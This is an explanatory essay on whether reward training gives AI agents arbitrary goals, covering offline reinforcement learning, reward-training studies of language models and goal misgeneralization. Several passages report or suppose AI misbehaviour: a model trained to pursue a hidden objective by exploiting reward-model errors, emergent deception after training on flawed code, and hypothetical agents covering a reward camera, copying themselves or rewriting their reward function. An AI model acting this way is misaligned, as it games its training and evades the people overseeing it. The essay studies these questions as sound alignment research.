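One of the tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At each step, the true reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A run ends when the robot falls over or after 1,000 steps. Under the negative reward, the robot loses reward for every step it stays upright and loses more for hopping forward, so it would do much better by falling over at once.

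The table shows results for ATAC, one of five algorithms that Li and colleagues tested. The data come from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert scores about 100. "Copying" means *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions without using the rewards.

| Robot and source of records | Records | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
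|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many stages of training | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, partly trained agent | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained agent and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
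| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

When the records came from a partly trained hopper, agents trained on all three wrong rewards hopped better than the agent trained on the true reward. The agent trained on the negative reward stayed upright for an average of 998 steps, compared with 457 in the records. This was a terrible result on its own training reward, because an agent acting at random would have fallen over quickly and incurred a much smaller penalty. The trained agent's fair score on the negative reward would therefore be below zero.

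Two of Li and colleagues' experimental choices explain part of the advantage over the true reward. They deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker data when they used wrong rewards. When they deleted the falls but kept the true reward, ATAC's score on the random-action records rose from 5.6 to 18.8. They also tuned the algorithm separately for each dataset and reward, choosing the settings that scored best on the true task, so the true reward slightly helped the agents trained on wrong ones. But neither choice explains why an agent penalized for hopping learned to hop.

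### Why the agent stays close to its records

An offline agent can't check whether an unfamiliar action is as good as it looks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates this with a choice between several options. An option with only a few recorded results may look best by luck. A *pessimistic* algorithm lowers its estimate of each option's value to account for uncertainty, so it prefers an option with a reliably good record. An agent that can explore often does better by raising uncertain estimates instead, because trying a doubtful option reveals how good it is.

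Over many steps, pessimism also discourages actions that lead *towards* unfamiliar situations. If every recorded path from a state soon ends, the algorithm gives a low value to that state and, in turn, to the actions that lead there. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the records a "survival instinct", which is a little misleading because the agent has no fear of death. For the hopper, staying within the records coincides with staying upright because the researchers removed the falls from them.

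Let μ(s,a) be how often the records contain action *a* in state *s*, let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the records, which may be wrong, and let $d_0$ be the distribution of starting states. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0)\le 0,\qquad c_\mu(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\mu(s,a)=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

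The agent maximizes its assigned reward, but only among policies that never take an unrecorded action. Equivalently, it maximizes $\tilde r-\lambda c_\mu$, where λ is a large weight. The programmer chooses $\tilde r$, but the algorithm and the data determine the penalty $\lambda c_\mu$, which remains when $\tilde r$ is zero.

Li and colleagues trained PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, on hopper records from many stages of training, which contain several ways of staying upright. Its agents stayed upright for all 1,000 steps with either the true or the negative reward, but they scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negative one. A hopper that stood still for the whole run would score about 31. The data seem to have kept both agents upright, while the reward determined whether they moved forward.

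### A key, some lava and 500 recordings

Li and colleagues also built a five-by-five grid world that makes the mechanism easier to follow. The true reward is 1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. Each run lasts up to 20 steps. The agent can pass through the lava. Once it reaches the key, it stays there and receives no further reward.

The dataset contains 100 identical recordings of the best route to the key and 400 identical recordings of a route into the lava. The lava recordings stop when the agent touches the lava, while the others continue to the end. Behaviour cloning copies the most common actions, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a simple pessimistic algorithm that uses a table of values, reaches the key and gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true, zero, random and negative rewards.

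With the negative reward, PEVI works backwards through the recordings roughly as follows:

1. Touching the lava now earns 1, and reaching the key costs 1.
2. The recordings contain nothing after the lava, so the algorithm assumes a very low value for whatever comes next. Suppose this value is −10.
3. The lava route is therefore worth about 1 − 10, or −9.
4. The recordings continue after the key, with no further gain or loss, so the key route is worth about −1.
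5. The agent chooses the key.

Unlike the offline agent, an agent that could gather new experience with the negative reward would discover that nothing terrible happens after it enters the lava, and it would learn to go there.

In 80% of the recordings, the agent goes into the lava, and behaviour cloning does the same because it imitates them. PEVI instead plans ahead to avoid the point where the recordings stop.

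### Positive data bias

If nearly everything an agent can do within its records is good behaviour, nearly any reward will produce good behaviour. Li and colleagues call this *positive data bias*. They say that the data are 1/ε-positively biased, for a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of possible rewards, if for every δ ≥ 0

$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\left[V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0)-V_r^{\pi}(d_0)\right]\le\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

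Here *r* is the true reward, π* is its optimal policy, and $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contains the policies that solve the constrained problem for $\tilde r$ to within an error of δ. The data are strongly biased towards good behaviour if, for the most harmful reward in the set, the worst policy that nearly solves the constrained problem still has a true return within about ε of π*'s.

The main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, given any reward in the set, will then with high probability learn a policy whose true return is within ε + O(ι) of the best. The error ι shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism. The theorem also requires the records to cover the actions of an optimal policy, and it does not account for how hard it is in practice to find a policy that stays within the records.

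Positive bias can arise when the records contain only the optimal policy's behaviour. Staying within them then means behaving optimally, which is why the expert half-cheetah did well with every reward. Positive bias can also come from a *length bias*, where longer recordings contain better behaviour. This often happens when people stop a robot before it does damage, or when a simulation ends after a fall.

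Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training agents on the three wrong rewards and dividing the best achievable return by the amount by which the worst agent falls short of it. On a scale where the best achievable return is 100, the worst agent trained on the partly trained hopper's records scores 91.5, so the estimate is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12. The estimate for the half-cheetah records that mix partly trained and expert behaviour is only 1.7.

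### Where the effect fails

The half-cheetah can't end a run by falling, so every recording has the same length and there is no length bias. With the mixed recordings, the wrong rewards roughly halved ATAC's score and left it below behaviour cloning. The reward also mattered more when the recordings came from many stages of training, because the agent had more choices while staying within them. Collecting more varied data can therefore make an offline agent more sensitive to mistakes in its reward.

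The effect also depended on the algorithm. CQL, which lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, scored 81.4 on the partly trained walker's records with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards. But it scored 2.1 with the true reward once the researchers deleted the falls, so the missing falls may explain the drop better than the wrong reward does. IQL gives more weight to recorded actions that turned out better than expected. With zero rewards, no action turns out better than any other, so IQL should behave like behaviour cloning, which just copies the recorded actions. On the partly trained hopper's records, IQL scored 53.1 and behaviour cloning scored 53.3.

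The fifth algorithm, Decision Transformer, predicts actions from past behaviour and a requested return, without explicitly maximizing anything. Its scores barely changed on most datasets, perhaps more because it made little use of the reward than because of pessimism.

Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World. For each task, they recorded a hand-written program 10 times as written and 100 times with noise added to its actions. ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of attempts when trained with the true reward and 92% when trained with its negative, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. On the hand-insertion task, however, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% when every reward was zero.

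The Meta-World bias came partly from how Li and colleagues ended the recordings. They ended each successful recording with a signal that the algorithms treated as staying at the goal forever, while failed recordings timed out after 500 steps. They note that the original version of Meta-World gives every recording the same length, so its data would not generally favour success in this way.

### Earlier and later evidence

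Others had already noticed that offline agents could perform well without the true reward. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that replacing all the rewards with zeros or a constant gave similar or better performance on many offline benchmarks. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) reported the same result in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* and proposed tasks that depend more on the reward. In one, the recorded data come from a robot travelling between random points on a grid, so they don't favour any destination. Shin and colleagues found that agents with learned rewards could perform tasks that nobody had explicitly demonstrated.

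Researchers who learn rewards from people's preferences now use wrong rewards to check their data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the true reward with Li and colleagues' three wrong ones and treats a dataset as unsuitable if agents do well with any of the wrong ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains IQL with true and zero rewards on each task. On most of its tasks, the true reward gives the upper limit on performance and the zero reward the lower limit, so the reward matters on those datasets. The same paper says that rewards have little effect on offline algorithms when the data contain only expert demonstrations.

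### Data bias and the argument from reward to goals

The mechanism that led the hopper to behave sensibly with a perverse reward can also produce harmful behaviour with a good one, so the hopper shouldn't be taken as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. If the grid-world recordings stopped at the key and continued after the lava, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would walk into the lava even with the true reward. Li and colleagues warn that offline agents can similarly pick up racial or gender biases from data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward won't easily remove them.

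Changing the records can also change behaviour, even when the reward stays the same. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets in a safety benchmark, then trained ATAC on what remained. ATAC met the benchmark's safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, and the best specialized algorithm for each task met it on 7. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

The hopper is also a problem for the argument that reinforcement learning demonstrates the thesis. Step 2 of that argument is that agents become skilled under very different rewards. In the grid world, agents trained on four different rewards all learned the same skill. Knowing an agent's training reward can therefore reveal very little about what it will do, unless we also know which behaviours the data allowed. Anyone who uses an offline agent as evidence for the thesis should show that changing the reward changes what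 the agent does. The forward-backward agents described earlier meet this standard much better, because they learned from records of broad exploration and a single trained agent behaved differently for different rewards.

None of this refutes the training reading, because a developer can collect new records or let the agent explore. But if the records contain no way to achieve a goal, changing the reward labels will not add one, so the effort of training for a goal has to include the effort of getting suitable experience. That effort could be large when the records are of human behaviour, and it makes experiments that use random rewards on language models harder to interpret.

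## Reward training on language models built from human text

Language models learn from enormous records of human behaviour, such as books, web pages and computer code. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, so it can write by adding one likely token after another. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the state is the text so far, each new token is an action, and the policy is the language model. Unlike DreamerV3 or the XLand agent, the language model can already do a great deal before it receives any reward.

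### What a reward can change

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) based rewards on people's judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to train a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way.

1. The pretrained model wrote four continuations of each passage, and a person chose the best.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score.
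3. PPO trained the language model to write continuations with high scores.

To keep the writing natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. For a passage *x* and a continuation *y*, the full reward was

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, ρ is the pretrained model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this reward has a simple form:

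$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reward multiplies probabilities set by pretraining. Suppose the pretrained model is 1,000 times as likely to write one continuation as another. With β = 1, the less likely one needs a score 6.9 points higher to become equally likely, because e^6.9 is about 1,000. A continuation that the pretrained model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

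After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. The model changed only modestly, because the researchers set the penalty so that a typical token in a 24-token continuation was only about one and a half times as likely under the trained model as under the original. In a related test with an automatic score for positive sentiment, a model trained without the penalty wrote incoherent strings of words, so the reward could steer the model's writing skill but not replace it.

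For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so nobody has to judge it. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, typically gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

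Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. RLVR therefore works best on problems that the pretrained model can already solve some of the time. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that RLVR may improve performance more by activating existing abilities than by adding new knowledge.

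### A reversed reward that left the writing fluent

While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write happy continuations, a bug flipped the sign of the whole training signal, including the penalty for drifting away from natural language. The same bug also flipped the penalty's own sign, so the two flips cancelled for the penalty and only the score stayed reversed. The model learned to get low scores while still writing natural English. In the notation above, its best policy was now proportional to ρ(y|x)e^(−r/β). Without the second flip, training would have encouraged the model to drift away from natural language, which should have produced gibberish.

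The researchers had told their human judges to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

Among early language models, this case comes closest to Bostrom's picture of skill with a replaceable goal. The same pretrained model, algorithm and human judgments produced fluent writing that served the opposite goal. But Ziegler and colleagues report no test of this model's general ability, so its fluency is the only evidence that its skill survived. The reversed task may also have been easier than the original, since the model could earn the reward every time with one kind of offensive text. The pretrained model must already have been able to write such text, or the reward would have had nothing to amplify.

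In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model a much stranger objective. They taught it about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had never been trained to exploit. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train a language model to pursue an unusual objective across new situations. To show that the objective did not reduce the model's ability, researchers would also have to compare its scores in subjects such as mathematics and programming with those of a copy trained for an ordinary objective.

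### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Although the reward redirected the model in the sign-error case, the content of the reward hardly seemed to matter in other experiments. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model had answered 49.4% correctly before this training.

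| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned to Qwen models by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama models, from Meta, and OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. There, rewards not based on the correct answer changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

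Part of Qwen's gain came from writing Python code more often. Before the reward training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of writing code by forcing the model to begin with a sentence about solving the problem in Python. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without further training. The same sentence cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

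Qwen's habit of writing Python doesn't fully explain these results. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that a common wrong answer may come from mostly sound reasoning, so rewarding it can still reinforce useful steps.

Some of the improvement may also reflect an artificially low starting score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen performed much worse with its official chat template, so much of what looked like learning was adaptation to the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to Shao and colleagues' work, a prompt unrelated to mathematics improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%. Random rewards achieved about as much, so the model probably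 didn't learn much mathematics from them.

### The dispute over the cause

Even if most of Qwen's answers were already correct, that would not explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could push the model in a consistent direction. GRPO compares answers within a group, making the rewarded ones more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones, so the algorithm also makes many correct answers less likely.

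In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a limit on how far one round of updates can move a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60%. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. Over many random updates, this difference could favour whatever the model already tended to write.

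Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to the training signal than the rest did. Accuracy often improved with clipping turned off and could fall with it on. Shao and colleagues had also seen some runs without clipping improve and others get worse, and attributed the difference to chance. Part of the two groups' disagreement is therefore about whether those improvements need an explanation.

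Wu and colleagues blame *contamination*, meaning that test questions and answers appeared in the pretraining text. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Both scored zero on a newer benchmark. Random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea by looking for the mechanism inside Qwen that triggers the retrieval.

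To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. This is good evidence that contamination contributed to the MATH-500 result. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because long calculations with decimal answers also require different skills from competition problems.

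Chen and colleagues think that the strength of the model matters more than contamination. In one run with random rewards, a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before its training became unstable. A smaller and weaker Qwen model, which may also have seen the test questions, did not make similar gains. This weakens the case for contamination but doesn't eliminate it, because both of the models behind the improved Llama show signs of having seen MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

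Their mathematical argument is less convincing. If $n_c$ of the *G* answers in a group are correct, they calculate the average damage from random rewards as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, this expression equals 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It also equals the signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so on average random rewards remove all of that signal, for strong and weak models alike. A strong model loses less only because correct rewards would have given it less signal. This smaller loss can explain why a strong model's training is steadier, but it doesn't explain why the model improves.

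The latest evidence points to what the model learned before the reward training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and a later one trained on a further five billion tokens of more carefully selected text. The researchers recorded answers from each copy and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both copies on the same answers and rewards, 16 times for each combination.

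| Source of answers | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set of answers, so answer quality can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues also found gains on artificially generated problems, which the model can't have memorized. But the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain of 4.5 points in its row of the table. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Selecting the best run also uses information about correct answers that the rewards didn't contain.

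In another experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens. With an instruction to solve a mathematics problem still in place, training on random rewards raised one copy of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. This suggests that the instruction triggered an approach the model had already learned, and that random updates sometimes strengthened that approach.

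*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. I think contamination explains much of the original Qwen result, but the OLMo-2 experiments show that random rewards can help without it.

Under any of these explanations, Qwen's improvement doesn't show a model becoming skilled at earning a random reward, because every policy has the same expected reward when a coin toss decides it. Most of Qwen's competence came from earlier data, as with the offline hopper.

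The content of the reward clearly mattered when Wu and colleagues used *inverted* rewards, which penalized correct answers and rewarded incorrect ones. The model's performance on new arithmetic problems quickly collapsed. They interpret this as a loss of mathematical ability, but a model that had simply learned to give the answers that were rewarded would also get the problems wrong. Restoring the correct reward and measuring how quickly the model recovers could distinguish these explanations. If it needed only a few updates, it had probably kept its ability and learned not to use it.

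### Goals that come in bundles

Training on a reward or a set of examples can also change more of a model's behavior than developers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. Some of the models then gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, though not consistently. The researchers used example outputs instead of a reward, so the result concerns further training in general.

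Later work has examined which broad changes follow from narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activity inside a model before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. In one experiment, they also varied the learning schedule to look for a way to teach the narrow task equally well with less broad change, but found no strong examples. The broad changes seem to depend partly on associations that were already in the model.

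Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model has to learn to imitate many different characters to predict text by many different people. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. On this account, an example of bad behaviour is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Let *c* be a character and *D* the training examples:

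$$P(c\mid D)\;\propto\;P(c)\,P(D\mid c)$$

Suppose the model begins with 99% of its weight on a careful programmer and 1% on a malicious one. The careful programmer writes flawed code 1% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. After one flawed example, the malicious programmer has 48% of the weight, and after two, 99%. The malicious programmer would probably also give bad advice on other subjects, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

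Now suppose the user asks for flawed code, perhaps to teach a security class. Both characters would supply it, so the example is almost no evidence about which one is writing. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), a summary of the theory, describes a finding that fits this: the broad change disappears when the prompt explicitly requests the harmful code. According to the same summary, the theory also draws on studies of models' internal features, so it doesn't depend only on this result.

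Bundling doesn't make any combination of skill and goal impossible, but it does affect the training reading. A developer might want a model that secretly writes flawed code but is otherwise kind and honest. Few human authors are like that, so the developer may need extra examples to keep the model from learning the other traits of a malicious character. Changing the context can sometimes remove that need, as the security class does, but it also changes the goal, because a model that supplies flawed code on request isn't trying to deceive its users.

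### Does human text narrow or widen the range of goals?

One view is that human text narrows the goals that training can reach. The formula for the best policy gives this some support, because a reward can only reweight what the pretrained model might write. Human authors want money, love, revenge and knowledge, but hardly any devote their lives to counting sand. Further training of a model built from their writing should therefore tend to produce humanlike characters with humanlike goals. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that Anthropic would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't humanlike.

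The opposite view is that human text widens the range of possible goals, because it describes almost every motive that people have had or imagined. It includes sincere writing by fanatics and con artists, novels about them, and detailed discussions of machines that make paperclips. A model trained from scratch has to learn any such motive from rewards alone, while a language model may need only a little more training to adopt a character it can already imitate. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, a sign error was enough to train the model towards the opposite of its intended goal.

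A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* takes a position between these two, suggesting that models trained on broad human data are good at pursuing any goal that humans would plausibly have. This would be a more limited orthogonality than Bostrom's, but still worrying, since humans have plausibly had some terrible goals.

These views conflict less than they seem to if the question is how much training each goal needs. Pretraining may mean that humanly familiar goals need less training than they would in an agent trained from scratch, while very alien goals still need a lot. Then ρ(*g*), the amount of training needed for goal *g* relative to an ordinary goal, would be close to 1 for a large family of humanlike goals and much higher outside it. The training reading would be roughly true of human goals but doubtful for "almost any goal".

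The experiments described above don't settle how much more training a model needs, or how much ability it loses, as its goal becomes stranger. Marks and colleagues trained a model on an odd hidden objective, but they had first taught it about that objective in words. This suggests developers might reach some alien goals by adding text about them before applying any reward. A fair test would train identical copies of one pretrained model for goals ranging from ordinary to bizarre, then compare how much training each copy needed and which abilities it kept. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on these methods, describes *character training*, the deliberate shaping of a model's personality, as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

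The answer may also change as developers use more reinforcement learning. The penalty that kept Ziegler and colleagues' model close to its pretrained version is optional, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero. Without the penalty, the model stays near human text only because its training is short and each update is small. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training after pretraining will make models less like the characters in human text. It also leaves open whether such training already gives models goals separate from the Assistant's.

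Another commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* expects the kind of training to matter as well. They think a chat model should be easy to train towards friendly conversation and hard to train towards seeking power, and that the reverse should be true of an agent trained on long strategic games. If so, the move from chatbots to agents that carry out long plans would change which goals are easy to train, even if developers still started from the same human text.

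## Whether a trained policy has its reward as a final goal

An agent trained on a reward R usually learns to earn R, at least in situations like those it trained on. The argument for the orthogonality thesis also needs the agent to have R as a final goal, which the standard algorithms don't guarantee. Since a trained policy can run without a reward signal, any final goal the agent has must be in the policy.

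Philosophers who use reinforcement learning to model people and animals face a similar puzzle. De Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on reward. It should be a simple signal that updates behaviour, and it should also be the thing of basic value that the creature is trying to achieve.

### Reward as reinforcement

The AI researcher Alexander Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally do not try to maximize reward. If a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, for example, he thinks the reward is usually better understood as strengthening the computations that led to it, such as those for recognizing trash, approaching it and putting it away. He thinks most practitioners instead treat the reward as a measure of how good it is to have the trash put away.

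The REINFORCE update fits this description because it strengthens a rewarded action regardless of why the robot took it. If the robot picked up a can because the can was shiny, the update may strengthen its response to shiny things. Most of the game-playing agents described earlier don't receive their reward as an input. AdA does, so it could represent the reward, but it could do so without having reward as a final goal.

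One commenter on the essay replied that training searches for policies that get a lot of reward. A system that understood its situation well could choose whatever actions it expected to lead to reward. Where those actions differed from completing the task, it would get more reward than a system that simply did the task, so training should come to favour it. For example, a robot rewarded based on a camera pointed at the floor could cover the camera instead of cleaning.

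This reply depends on what the agent tries. An update can only strengthen behaviour that has occurred, so a robot that has never covered the camera has not been directly reinforced for doing so. It might still work out that covering the camera would increase its reward, but it would need some reason to care about the reward.

Steven Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* describes model-based agents that imagine possible plans and judge them with a learned value function. Training keeps correcting the value function to match the actual rewards, but only after the agent has acted. When a plan is unlike anything the agent has tried, the agent decides whether to go ahead based on the value function's forecast, which may be wrong. If the agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function, the correction may come too late.

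Byrnes gives the example of addictive drugs, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to them. Some alcoholics change their own reward to match what they already value by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. An artificial agent could similarly come to value finishing its task, then avoid experiences that would teach it to value reward.

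However, Byrnes also thinks that continued training can make an agent's motivations fit the reward function too closely. The agent then exploits every mistake in the function and, in the extreme case, takes control of the reward signal, which researchers call *wireheading*. Stopping the updates early might prevent this, but it could leave the agent with rough motivations that lead to the wrong behavior in unfamiliar situations. On this account, whether a model-based agent pursues reward depends on what it has experienced and when its values stopped changing.

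Turner's argument is a convincing reason to reject the assumption that a trained agent must want its reward, but it gives much weaker support for predicting that no agent will, especially when agents know a lot about how developers train them.

### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training.

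Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a game from the ProcGen benchmark. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

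Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see coins would miss them, since it would still run into some by accident. The trained agent missed less often, which suggests that the coin had some influence on it. They also found that putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. An agent that ignored the coin could have lost only about 2% of its training reward, so a very small difference in reward can have a large effect on what an agent pursues.

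PPO trains both a policy and a critic, which predicts returns. The critic should therefore be the part of the system most closely tied to reward. Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The reward was for the coin, but the critic's forecast was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

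In another experiment, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. It had apparently learned to treat a means as an end. People can make the same mistake when they write a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Even an agent that adopted such a reward perfectly would have a different final goal from the person who wrote it.

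Does an agent that always runs right have a *goal* of going right, or only a habit? Langosco and colleagues define the difference by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum is over possible goals *R*, the second is over fixed rules *d* for responding to observations, and η is the initial probability of each goal or rule. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation.

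They tested the definition in a grid world with paths that they generated themselves. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position belonged to an agent, but only 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The calculation is intractable in complex environments, and they did not apply it to the CoinRun network. It is reasonable to say that the network wants to go right, but this only describes its behaviour.

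### Rewards that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. If $\theta$ is a reward function and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the best return that it allows after action *a* in state *s*, the set is

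$$G_T=\Big\{\theta \;:\; a_s\in\arg\max_{a}Q_\theta(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s\in S_{\text{train}}\Big\}$$

Here $S_{\text{train}}$ contains the states visited in training, and $a_s$ is the action that the trained agent takes in state *s*.

Some rewards in this set are uninteresting. Rescaled versions of the training reward represent the same goal, and a reward of zero everywhere, which belongs to the set if ties count, makes every action equally good. But in CoinRun the set also contains rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level, which are different goals.

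Suppose one team gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the end. In every training level the two events happen at the same moment, so any policy earns the same return from both teams. If the teams started with the same network and the same random numbers, they would make identical REINFORCE updates and finish with the same agent. More training on these levels could not give one team's agent the goal of touching the coin and the other's the goal of reaching the end.

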